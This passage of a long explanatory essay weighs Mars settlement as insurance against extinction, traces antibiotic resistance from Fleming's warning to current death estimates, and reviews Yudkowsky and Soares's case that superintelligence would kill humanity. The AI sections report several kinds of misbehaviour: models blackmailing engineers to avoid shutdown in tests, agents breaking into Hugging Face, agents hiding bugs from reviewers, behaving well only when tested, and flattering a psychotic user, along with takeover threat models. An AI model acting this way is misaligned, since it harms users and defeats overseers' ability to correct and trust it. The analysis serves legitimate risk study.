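Musk's own dates reduce it further. The formula uses a single chance of being ready in time, but the hazards don't all arrive on the same schedule. An asteroid is as likely to hit in the 2090s as in the 2030s. If AI passes human intelligence in 2031 and Mars has no self-growing city until after 2046, a hostile superintelligence could easily come first. Lowering the chance that the settlement is ready in time from 10% to 1% for the AI row alone leaves:

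- 10% × 890.9 in a million = about 89 in a million for the other three hazards;
- 1% × 500 in a million = 5 in a million for AI.

The insurance is now worth 94 in a million, about a tenth of the original figure. In this example, AI makes up about 90% of the danger but only about 5% of what the insurance covers. If AI arrives later, as in the expert panel's median forecast of 2050, a Mars city would be more likely to be ready in time, but it would still have to survive what followed.

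### Musk's replies

Musk answered a similar criticism in July 2026. "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars," he wrote, in a post quoted in Basenor's *Musk on Mars*. He argues that distance makes survival more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The journey takes about six months, and the planets line up for it only every 26 months.

This reply works well for pandemics, because most infections would become apparent during the six-month journey. It also works fairly well for war, since settlers could see a missile months before it arrived. The Moon, which SpaceX wants to settle first, is only about three days away, so it offers much less such protection.

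Distance gives less protection against AI, because software can travel by radio. Settlers could cut the radio link to Earth and rely on simple computers, but they would lose a lot of help in a place where they need it badly. They would also have to do it before they knew that the AI was hostile. Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence that saw people as a threat might also look for survivors.

A Mars settlement might still escape an AI catastrophe. An AI with no aims of its own might help terrorists design a virus, and the danger would then be a pandemic. Or a misaligned system might wreck the power stations and factories it needed to reach Mars. A settlement would help in cases like these, so Hassabis's objection is a reason to reduce the AI term but not to remove it.

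When Patel raised the problem, Musk answered differently, saying, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about." He said he wanted consciousness and intelligence to spread as far as possible, ideally with humans "along for the ride", and he expected nearly all future intelligence to be artificial. On this view, if AI killed everyone and went on to settle the galaxy, part of what Musk wants to protect would survive.

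People who care about human survival would not count that as a success. Musk also told Patel that humans wouldn't control something vastly more intelligent than they are, which would be as true on Mars as on Earth. If permanently losing control is itself an existential catastrophe, settling a second planet would not protect against it.

### What a self-sufficient city needs

A city that could survive without Earth would have to make its own air, water, food, medicines and spare parts, including parts for its manufacturing machines. Some of these things have few suppliers even on Earth. Musk told Patel that only three companies cast the blades and vanes for large gas turbines, and that chip factories mostly depend on machines from about five companies. He said a new chip factory takes around five years to reach full production.

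Mars wouldn't need gas turbines, but a million settlers would need chips, or machines simple enough to run without them. Because chips weigh so little, Musk suggests sending them from Earth for the satellites he hopes to build on the Moon. That makes sense for a business, but a city that relied on those deliveries would fail his own test, although a large stock of spares could give settlers decades to learn to make their own.

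A Mars settlement would also need children, and nobody knows whether people can conceive, carry a pregnancy and grow up healthy in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* says the whole project depends on the untested assumption that they can.

In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, argue at length against settling Mars soon. Martian soil contains toxic salts called perchlorates, and people have little experience of living in sealed ecosystems. In 1991, eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a giant sealed greenhouse in Arizona. Oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. The Weinersmiths would rather spend decades on this kind of research and then send a large settlement than rush to send a small one. That delay would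 make a city less likely to be ready in time for any disaster this century.

They also argue that Earth would be a better place to live than Mars even after a nuclear war or severe climate change, because it would still have breathable air, liquid water and normal gravity. The argument is strong for asteroids and nuclear war, since some people on Earth would probably survive and rebuild. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic that kills everyone but leaves Earth habitable.

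### Could settling space make extinction more likely?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would increase the danger. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Colonies might fight wars with Earth or with each other, and governments would find it harder to inspect distant laboratories for dangerous technology, including AI.

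The insurance formula leaves this out. To include it, the risk that the settlement creates has to come off the total:

net value = value of the insurance − added risk of extinction

In the example, the settlement lowers the chance of extinction by 94 in a million, or about 1 in 10,600. If building it raises the chance by more than that, it does more harm than good.

Deudney's worries apply mainly to a future with several powerful, independent colonies. A town of a few thousand people who need deliveries from Earth has strong reason to avoid a war with it. But a settlement can't insure against extinction until it can survive without Earth, and by then it would also be freer to fight. Whether the settlers would want to depends on politics that nobody can predict with much confidence.

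### Refuges on Earth

People could also shelter from most of these hazards without leaving Earth, in bunkers, submarines or remote islands stocked for years without trade. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept ships away and nobody there died of the disease, while about a fifth of the population died in nearby Western Samoa. In a 2020 paper, public health researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest.

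A refuge on Earth is easier to reach than Mars, both for the people who need it and for anyone who wants to destroy it. But someone determined enough to carry a virus to every remote island might also find a way to get it to Mars, and a refuge on Earth could be ready much sooner than a Mars settlement.

Suppose a refuge has a 90% chance of being ready in time and only a 50% chance of surviving an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war that kills everyone else. In the example, those three hazards have a combined probability of 1,101 in a million:

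90% × 50% × 1,101 in a million = about 495 in a million

That is more than five times the 89 in a million that Mars provides against the same hazards, even though Mars would be a much better escape from each one. Neither refuges nor Mars would do much against a hostile superintelligence.

Mars has some advantages. It would protect people from a disaster that made the whole Earth uninhabitable, and an inhabited city might outlast a bunker that governments stop paying for. According to Proto Thema (2018), Musk has also argued that settlers could return and help rebuild after a new dark age on Earth.

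In the Tablet interview, Musk also suggested a cheaper idea, engraving human knowledge on stone or another durable material and storing it on the Moon and Mars. Tribuna's *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) reports that the proposal has no budget, launch date or mission. Survivors who had forgotten how to build modern machines couldn't fetch a library from the Moon, so a copy inside a mountain on Earth would be more useful unless settlers brought the library back.

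### Comparing Mars settlement with AGI

AGI is a possible source of harm, while a Mars settlement is a possible remedy, so it makes little sense to ask which is the bigger problem. Their probabilities can't be compared directly either, because estimates for AGI give the chance of a disaster and estimates for Mars give the chance that the project works. The forecast dates can be compared, and Musk's put powerful AI well before a self-sufficient city on Mars.

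It makes more sense to compare the scale and tractability of settling Mars with those of work on making AI safe. In the example, a hostile superintelligence has a 10,000 in a million chance of killing everyone. Safety research that cut this risk by 1% would lower it by 100 in a million, slightly more than the whole Mars settlement would.

The two remedies also save different people. A settlement saves the people living in it and any descendants, while the 8 billion people on Earth still die. If only people now alive or living in the settlement count, a 94 in a million chance of saving a million settlers is worth 94 lives in expectation, and reducing the AI risk by 100 in a million is worth 800,000. The remedies are about equally valuable only to someone who cares almost entirely about whether humanity has a future.

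Cost is harder to compare. SpaceX has spent about $15 billion on Starship, the rocket it wants to use for Mars, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. A city would cost far more. But Starship is also meant to launch satellites and data centres for profit, and most of its investors would probably not have given the money to AI safety or island refuges instead, so it may divert little funding from either. A government or charity, by contrast, would have to choose between spending its next million dollars on Mars and spending it on these alternatives.

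## Antibiotic resistance: a predicted harm that can now be counted

Antibiotic resistance is a closer comparison for the possible harms of AGI than Mars settlement is, and it shows what can happen after an early warning. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that misuse would make bacteria resistant to it. Resistance was still rare then. Researchers now estimate that it kills more than a million people a year.

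### How resistance arises

Bacteria differ slightly from each other because they make copying errors when they divide and also pick up genes from other bacteria. By chance, a few may be able to survive a drug that kills the rest. The survivors then multiply with less competition.

Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and ten of them can survive a low dose of penicillin. The low dose kills the rest. If the ten survivors double every hour, the patient will carry a billion again in just over a day, almost all of them able to survive another low dose. A higher dose might have killed the ten as well.

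In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) advised, "If you use penicillin, use enough." He gave the example of a hypothetical Mr X, who treats a sore throat with too little penicillin. The bacteria become resistant and infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works.

Even a correct course of antibiotics kills vulnerable bacteria throughout the body and leaves more room for resistant ones, so resistance depends on the total amount that people and farms use as well as on whether patients take too little. The patient benefits from the drug, but much of the harm falls on people who later catch the resistant bacteria.

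### How many people it kills

Ordinary death statistics miss many deaths from resistance because they record only one underlying cause for each death. If a cancer patient dies of an infection from a chemotherapy line, the death counts as a cancer death.

Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, made the most thorough estimate so far, as part of the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project. They collected 520 million records, including hospital discharges, laboratory tests, drug sales and death certificates that list several causes. The estimates cover 22 kinds of bacteria in 204 countries and territories. For each place, year and age group, the researchers estimated:

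1. how many deaths involved sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs;
2. what type of infection was responsible, such as pneumonia or a blood infection;
3. which bacteria caused it;
4. how often those bacteria resisted each drug;
5. how much more likely a resistant infection was to kill the patient than a treatable one.

The last step can produce two different death tolls. Suppose 400 people catch a resistant infection and 48 (12%) die. If the infection had been treatable, 36 (9%) would have died. All 48 deaths are associated with resistance, but only the 12 extra deaths are attributable to it. The attributable figure is the better measure of what new drugs could achieve, because patients would still catch the infection. The associated figure is more useful for judging a vaccine, which would prevent the infection.

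Naghavi and colleagues estimate 1.14 million attributable deaths in 2021 (95% uncertainty interval 1.00 to 1.28 million) and 4.71 million associated deaths (4.23 to 5.19 million). The ratio between the two is about the same as in the example, which implies that resistance made these infections roughly a third more deadly on average.

These death figures are estimates, not direct counts. Only 23 countries supplied data for the first two steps, and seven countries and territories had no data for any step. The researchers also had to assume that resistance makes a given infection more deadly by the same proportion everywhere and at every age. Better laboratory records would improve the estimates.

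### The forecast to 2050

If current trends continue, Naghavi and colleagues expect 39.1 million attributable deaths from 2025 to 2050, with a range of 33.0 to 46.0 million. That averages about 1.5 million a year. Annual attributable deaths would rise to 1.91 million in 2050, when associated deaths would reach 8.22 million.

Most of the increase in deaths comes from a larger and older population. After adjusting for age, the researchers expect the death rate to fall from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. Deaths among people aged 70 and over would more than double, while deaths among children under five would halve. Because most of the additional deaths would be among older people, the number of healthy years lost to resistance would rise by only about 9%, compared with 70% for deaths.

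Annual deaths associated with antibiotic resistance barely rose between 1990 and 2019. A larger and older population added about 2.5 million deaths a year, and changes in the bacteria that cause infections, together with more widespread resistance, added another 0.9 million. Better prevention and treatment of sepsis reduced the total by about 3.1 million. Among young children, deaths attributable to resistance fell from 488,000 in 1990 to 193,000 in 2021, as vaccination and clean water spread.

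The forecast leaves out the possibility that a dangerous new resistant bacterium will appear, so it could be too low. It also includes two scenarios with better outcomes.

In one scenario, countries with poor health care improve it enough by 2030 that their patients survive severe infections about as often as patients in rich countries with weaker health care. That would prevent 92 million deaths by 2050. This is more than the 39.1 million deaths attributable to resistance because better care would also save people whose infections were never resistant. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much of the resistance problem can be solved. Improving care that much by 2030 is also a very optimistic assumption.

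In the other scenario, companies develop new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, which have an extra outer membrane that keeps many antibiotics out. The researchers assume that these drugs would halve the deaths from such bacteria by 2036. That would prevent 11.1 million deaths and leave about 28 million.

Antibiotic resistance is therefore a fairly tractable problem. Doctors know that vaccines, clean water, hospital hygiene and access to existing antibiotics save lives, and researchers can estimate how many. Nobody can make a similar estimate for research on AI misalignment.

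### The forecast of 10 million deaths a year

The best-known forecast is much higher. A 2014 review for the British government, led by the economist Jim O'Neill, projected that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. The projection started from about 700,000 deaths a year, according to *Resistance proportions for eight priority antibiotic-bacterium combinations*, and included drug-resistant malaria and HIV as well as bacteria.

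Journalists and health agencies often repeated the figure of 10 million deaths a year without caveats. In *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016) traced it to a scenario by the consultancy KPMG, in which the number of infections doubles and the share that are resistant jumps by 40 percentage points, then stays level. They found no data to support the scenario, which also assumes that each infection will remain as deadly as before, although hospitals were getting better at treating sepsis.

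The starting figures were weak too. To estimate infections outside the bloodstream, the review relied on ratios from two earlier studies, one with 12 relevant bloodstream infections and the other with four. It gave no uncertainty range for its 10 million figure.

The older review forecast 10 million deaths by multiplying infections by the extra risk of death from resistance. Its forecast is therefore more comparable to the 1.91 million attributable deaths that Naghavi and colleagues forecast for 2050. The older forecast is about five times higher, although part of the gap comes from malaria and HIV. Naghavi and colleagues compare it with their estimate of associated deaths instead, which makes the two forecasts look fairly close.

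The critics still considered resistance a large problem that needed urgent action, and a problem can be large even if a forecast overstates it. But two groups of researchers reached very different death totals for resistance, which was already killing people. Forecasts of deaths from AGI have no existing death toll to start from, so they are unlikely to agree more closely.

### How Britain responded to Fleming's warning

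Britain restricted penicillin during the Second World War because it was scarce. By 1947 there was enough for everyone, and the government had to decide whether shops could sell it freely. It consulted Fleming and three other experts, who all advised against it.

Aneurin Bevan, the health minister, told the House of Commons that penicillin should not become "the plaything of quacks" who sold penicillin lipstick, rouge and waistbands (Hansard, 1947). His bill allowed the public to get the drug only through a doctor, dentist or vet, or by taking a prescription to a chemist. The MP John Mellor objected that penicillin was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug, so controlling it would be "a novel step". He accepted some control but wanted the law to expire after five years, when doctors would know more.

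Bevan seems to have misunderstood part of the science. He spoke as if the patient's body became resistant, rather than the bacteria. The law was still sensible, because restricting careless use was the right policy in either case.

The experts didn't support every possible restriction. In the House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1947), Lord Strabolgi pointed out that doctors could still prescribe penicillin lozenges in any quantity, and that a patient who sucked them now and then could breed resistant bacteria. He read out a letter in which one of Fleming's colleagues reported that Fleming opposed going further than the bill.

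In 1949 researchers discovered by accident that small amounts of antibiotics in feed made livestock grow faster, and American farmers quickly began using them this way. In 1953 the British government proposed allowing this too. Britain was still rationing meat, and one MP estimated that penicillin would bring a pig to market 12 days sooner on 46 pounds less feed.

Iain Macleod, the new health minister, introduced the bill in May (Hansard, 1953). He began by listing the dangers of using such drugs inexpertly, and the first was that too low a dose could produce resistant bacteria. A few minutes later he proposed feeding pigs antibiotics at 2 to 20 parts per million. He discussed whether people who ate the pork might gain weight and whether a black market in penicillin might develop, but not whether the pigs might breed resistant bacteria.

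Barnett Stross, a doctor and MP, did warn that resistant bacteria might evolve in the pigs and that if they spread to humans "we may find ourselves in trouble". He still welcomed the bill wholeheartedly because it would produce more food, and Parliament passed it.

In 1969 a committee under the biologist Michael Swann concluded that Stross's worry was justified. The agriculture minister told Parliament that giving antibiotics to livestock had produced resistant bacteria and was a hazard to human health (Hansard, 1969). The committee wanted to stop farmers from using penicillin and tetracyclines, both medically important antibiotics, to make animals grow faster.

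The reforms that followed reduced neither antibiotic use nor resistance, according to *Toxic confusion*, a history of farm antibiotics in West Germany. In *Swann Song*, Kirchhelle (2018) argues that the committee's approach left antibiotics prescribed by vets without effective oversight. The European Union banned all antibiotic growth promoters from 2006, more than half a century after Stross's warning. Meat production did not fall substantially, but *Antibiotic Use in European Pig Production* reports that farms in Denmark and the Netherlands began using more antibiotics as medicine.

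Fleming's warning helped to keep penicillin off shop shelves within two years. It did much less to keep the drug out of animal feed, even though politicians knew about resistance and some saw its connection to feed. Antibiotics in feed saved farmers money immediately, while the harm was uncertain, came later and fell on other people. AI companies and their customers may face similar incentives, even if they accept that the technology is dangerous.

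### Comparing early warnings about resistance and AI

In *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, AI Impacts researcher Harlan Stewart (2023) compared Fleming's warning with warnings about advanced AI. Stewart used five features that his colleague Katja Grace had applied to the physicist Leó Szilárd's warnings about nuclear weapons: timing, novelty, scientific concern, the complexity of the prediction, and feedback.

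Stewart thinks resistance became urgent in the late 1960s. By then more than 80% of infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections, were resistant, and companies were finding new antibiotics more slowly. Fleming's warning therefore came at least 20 years earlier. For AI, Stewart counts from the first Singularity Summit, a 2006 conference on the future of AI, which gives 21 years of warning if AGI arrives in 2027 and 44 if it arrives in 2050.

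The two periods of warning began differently, though. Doctors had already seen penicillin-resistant infections in 1942, during early trials of the drug, so Fleming was predicting that an existing problem would spread. In 2006, nobody had seen an AI system capable enough to be dangerous in the way people feared.

Resistance was also a fairly novel problem. Doctors were used to worrying about overdoses, but not about one patient's low dose harming someone else. In the 1930s they had seen a few infections resist earlier drugs, but they didn't understand why. Stewart considers AI risk even more novel, because researchers in the 1940s could grow resistant bacteria in a dish, while nobody can study a superhuman intelligence in a laboratory.

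That remains true of superintelligence, but misaligned behaviour in weaker systems, such as the Hugging Face break-in, has since made the risk from AI more like that of antibiotic resistance in the 1940s. However, the bacteria Fleming studied were the same kind of thing as those that later killed people, whereas a superintelligence might behave quite differently from today's agents.

Stewart also finds that scientists in the 1940s were more concerned about resistance than AI researchers were about AI. He contrasts the unanimous advice of four government-chosen advisers in 1947 with a 2022 survey in which 18% of machine learning experts called the alignment problem unreal or unimportant. The comparison is rough because the four advisers may not represent their whole profession, and Stewart found no 1940s survey of scientists. Some experts were also less worried. In 1948 the bacteriologist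 Amalia Voureka found that resistant bacteria could become sensitive to penicillin again, and argued that the problem might be less severe than people feared.

Since Stewart's April 2023 report, many prominent AI scientists have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, though others, such as Ng, remain unconvinced. Agreement among scientists may matter less than it seems. In the 1950s, scientists broadly agreed that antibiotic resistance was real, but few worked on it, possibly because they expected drug companies to keep finding new antibiotics. Hardly anyone noticed when the bacteriologist Mary Barber tested the effect of restricting antibiotic use in a hospital.

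For Fleming's prediction to come true, bacteria had to evolve resistance, penicillin had to become plentiful, somebody had to invent a form that people could swallow, and patients had to misuse it. In 1944 one physician overlooked the possibility of a swallowable form and concluded that resistance was less of a danger with penicillin than with older drugs, because patients couldn't easily inject themselves. Penicillin tablets went on sale in 1951.

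Someone who followed the research could have foreseen each of these steps fairly easily, and natural selection was already a well-established theory. The argument that AI could be catastrophic also has several steps, but Stewart considers them harder to predict because they rest on less established theory and less evidence. Forecasters have gained a lot of evidence since 2023 about how fast AI is improving, but they have much less about whether a superintelligence would want to harm anyone.

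The analogy is weakest on the last feature, feedback. A bacteriologist could learn within days whether a low dose produced resistant bacteria. Learning whether a policy worked took far longer, and Britain took 16 years to reconsider antibiotics in feed. Stewart argues that even this slow feedback was enough to avoid the worst outcome, because resistance spread slowly.

AI developers also get feedback, sometimes quickly, as after the Hugging Face break-in. If AI causes harm gradually, through many small failures, developers and governments may be able to correct their mistakes as doctors did. But 16 years would be far too slow if AI becomes much more capable within a year or two.

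A laboratory can also test for resistance directly, by exposing bacteria to a drug and seeing whether they grow. An AI system that recognises a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, so a good result would be less reassuring.

Antibiotic resistance also has a less severe worst case than AGI. If every antibiotic stopped working, surgery, childbirth and cancer treatment would become much more dangerous, and many millions of people could die. Human extinction would still be very unlikely, because people lived without antibiotics until the 1940s. Someone who cares mainly about existential catastrophe therefore has little reason to rank resistance above AGI. For someone who counts only people now alive, the ranking depends on how the expected deaths from AI compare with the 39 million forecast from resistance.

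### What governments are doing now

Resistance appears on official lists of serious risks, and most governments have a plan for it. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans* (2026) reports that 173 of the 183 countries that completed a survey have developed a plan, compared with 79 countries in 2017. But only 22% say they have both funded their plan and fully carried it out.

Even that figure may be too high, because governments assessed themselves. It is probably an improvement on 2023, when 11.3% of countries were funding their plans, according to Naghavi and colleagues, although the two questions may have differed.

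Many countries also can't tell which drugs will work. Only 36% of countries have a national laboratory equipped to test the bacteria and fungi that WHO asked about, against a target of 80% by 2030. Just over half have systems to track antibiotic use and resistance. Without a test, a doctor may prescribe an antibiotic that doesn't help the patient and encourages resistance in other bacteria.

The same gaps make it hard to know how common resistance is. WHO estimates that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant. But *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports that 48% of countries sent no data that year, and about half of the rest lacked the systems to produce reliable figures.

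Researchers have proposed cutting deaths from resistance by 10% between 2019 and 2030, but Naghavi and colleagues expect attributable deaths to rise from 1.20 million to 1.28 million. Eighty years after Fleming's lecture, scientists understand the problem, most governments acknowledge it and several remedies work, yet few countries have fully funded their plans. Governments might likewise be convinced that AGI is dangerous and still not fully fund their response.

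### Finding antibiotics with AI

AI may also help to treat resistant infections, for example by searching existing chemicals for new drugs. *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea* (Nahas, 2026) describes how researchers trained an AI to choose promising gonorrhoea drugs from 6 million molecules. One candidate cleared the infection in an artificial model of the vagina. The model lets researchers test a drug without risking a patient's health, but it can't show how the drug would affect the rest of the body.

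Another approach is to design new molecules. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative AI to invent possible antibiotics for gonorrhoea and for MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists several common drugs. Researchers are still testing them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping scientists invent new weapons against superbugs* (2026).

In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics announced that a patient with a resistant *E. coli* infection had been given phages, viruses that infect bacteria, designed by its AI. *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026) reports that neither antibiotics nor the available phages had worked. The new phages eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but the company has not said whether they helped the patient (EconoTimes, *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given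 to One Patient*, 2026).

AI has therefore made it easier to find candidate antibiotics, but each one still has to pass trials in people, and a company has to find it worth selling. New antibiotics often earn little because doctors sensibly reserve them for infections that nothing else can treat. Bacteria will also evolve resistance to antibiotics found with AI, and resistance to earlier antibiotics often appeared before they went on sale.

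More capable AI could speed up much of this work, so slowing AGI down would do some harm here, though less than the total death toll from resistance suggests. Even the steady supply of new drugs in Naghavi and colleagues' scenario would prevent less than a third of the deaths they forecast, and many patients die because they can't get antibiotics that already exist.

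## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": the argument that AI could end humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI, unlike antibiotic resistance, would probably kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Soares is its president. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) describes MIRI as probably the first organised group to try to stop AI from destroying the world.

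The claim is conditional. Steven Adler points out in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence won't kill anyone if AI progress tapers off first. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could learn to build a safe superintelligence by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight learned by jumping off hilltops, but that the first serious error might leave nobody alive to try again.

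*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, acknowledges a small chance of survival. It compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody should count on it. In *The Problem*, a separate essay, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

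### The argument in four steps

1. A highly capable AI will pursue goals. For this to be true, long and difficult projects must require a system that keeps steering towards some outcome in the world.
2. Training does not reliably give the AI the goals its developers intended. For this to be true, wrong goals must survive both training and testing.
3. Most goals give the AI reasons to gain resources and resist correction. For this to lead to extinction, at least one of its goals must be open-ended, so that more resources always help, and it must not care enough about people to leave them what they need.
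4. A much more capable system would win a conflict with humanity. For this to be true, it must be able to turn its intelligence into physical power before people or other AI systems can stop it.

The argument also assumes that AI won't stop at the human level. MIRI points out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from random play to playing better than any human in three days, and that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AI may take much longer to overtake the best scientists and generals, but there is no obvious reason why it would stop at their level.

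### Does AI want anything?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, used to reject the argument at its first step. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls objecting mainly that an AI would need desires before it could want to kill everyone, and that it wasn't at all clear it had any. The recording was never released. Gowers suspects his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky, though there were also problems with the sound.

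Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection in *Learning to Want*. They say an AI "wants" an outcome when it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering towards that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Whether it feels anything is a separate matter, as it was in Russell's reply to Ng.

*The Road to Wanting* describes this kind of behaviour as a matter of degree. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check for problems. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away each time, and one wasp repeated the routine forty times. A wasp from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. A beaver whose twigs keep breaking can probably find better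 ones. Animals that could get around more obstacles left more offspring. *The Road to Wanting* predicts that AI training will favour the same ability, because a system that can change its plan completes more tasks than one that follows a script.

Some critics remain unpersuaded. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a "crafty sentient AI" bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as if it had preferences. The philosopher Maarten Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers "nothing much". A commenter in the online discussion *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes a more precise objection, that a system can be very good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If someone asks it how to produce the most Y, it may work on that just as readily. Similarly, a navigation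 app can find the quickest route to any address without having a preferred destination.

That is a good description of an AI that only answers questions, but companies also sell agents. An agent works out which action would best advance its task, takes that action, looks at the result and starts again. It behaves as though it wants to finish the task, even if the model inside it is as indifferent as the navigation app. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved this way.

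However, this defends a weaker claim than the book needs. An agent of this kind gets its goal from the user and drops it when the task is over. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an AI with its own goals, which last from one task to the next and concern the outside world. MIRI's favourite example of relentless goal pursuit is the chess program Stockfish. It plays to win every game, but it has never tried to stop anyone from closing it, because its goal covers only the moves on the board.

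MIRI expects this difference to shrink as AI takes on longer projects. An AI that runs a company for ten years has to pursue some aim throughout, through changes that its instructions didn't cover. Companies would pay a lot for such a system, so someone will probably try to build it. The first step of the argument is therefore well supported for goals within a task, but less so for lasting goals that the AI would protect from its own developers.

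Gowers no longer dismisses the danger, though no single argument changed his mind. He had always worried more about climate change, and he knew he had thought much less about AI. He had also deliberately avoided the subject because he feared it would leave him with moral obligations he didn't want. For the same reason, he had never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

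In the summer of 2026 another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of his new institute, and Gowers decided he should think harder about the subject. Gowers read *If Anyone Builds It* within a day and found it better than he expected. He also learned some disturbing details of the Hugging Face break-in that he had missed.

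He now calls his old objections "layer-1" arguments, the kind that occur to people when they first think about an issue. Layer 2 consists of the standard replies, layer 3 of replies to those, and so on. He had been annoyed by climate deniers who repeated claims whose rebuttals anyone could find with a quick Google search, and realised that he had been doing something similar. He hasn't adopted the opposite view, and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. This seems reasonable, since someone who gives up the objection that AI has no wants still has three more steps of the argument to assess.

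### Can developers choose an AI's goals?

Developers build a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, instead of writing its goals into code. They understand this process much better than its result. Soares calls such systems "grown rather than crafted" in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

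Different goals can earn the same score in training. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the answers that users like. A chatbot that learns to help people and one that learns to please them will do about equally well, as long as none of those users has an illness that flattery makes worse. The difference appears later, when someone in a psychotic episode says he is the chosen one and the chatbot agrees. Soares finds this example telling because the same models, when asked directly, answer that the person should get some sleep.

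People who grade an AI's work also make mistakes. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* points out that training will therefore sometimes reward an AI for deceiving them. For example, if a coding agent hides a bug and the reviewer approves the work, the agent is rewarded for hiding it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and the people it produced liked sweet and fatty food, which kept them healthy while such food was scarce. Humans later invented Oreos and birth control. Someone watching early humans eat well and have children would have seen little sign of what their descendants would do with better technology.

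Soares uses this to answer the common objection that AI models are becoming better behaved. He argues that behaviour should improve whether developers are teaching AI good values or AI is learning odd goals that happen to overlap with good behaviour during training, so the improvement is not evidence either way.

This goes too far, because the improvement is useless as evidence only if both theories make it equally likely. Suppose the improvement had a 95% chance of appearing if AI is learning good values, and an 80% chance if it is learning odd ones. Someone who first thought the two theories equally likely should now give the first one a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. That is a small change from 50%, so Soares is nearly right. He is also right that a better test would put AI in situations unlike its training, where the two theories predict different behaviour.

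A bigger weakness in the comparison with evolution is that natural selection has no foresight, while developers can choose their examples, test the result and retrain a model before they release it. Dog breeders also select for behaviour, and they have bred many friendly dogs. Developers also train a language model on an enormous amount of text about what people value before they start to train its conduct. MIRI accepts that AI training is much less random than natural selection, but thinks that both tend to find simple solutions first, and that a simple substitute for a goal may be easier to learn than the goal itself.

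Anthropic has run a test close to the one Soares wants. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes later attempts to train this behaviour out of older versions of Anthropic's Claude in several ways.

Training Claude on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. The researchers also trained it on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This cut misbehaviour to less than a third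 of its earlier level, though the material had nothing to do with the test.

The first result is what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, since the model learned to pass the test and little else. The other two results count against their argument. Good behaviour spread to situations the training didn't cover, possibly because the model had learned reasons as well as right answers.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed models different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical training on examples of good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. Similarly, two shop assistants might both refuse to sell a faulty ladder, one because a customer might fall and the other because a customer might sue, and their manager couldn't tell them apart by watching them refuse. This supports Soares's point that good behaviour in training doesn't settle what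 an AI values. But the experiment also helps the case against him, because it gave developers a new way to influence those values.

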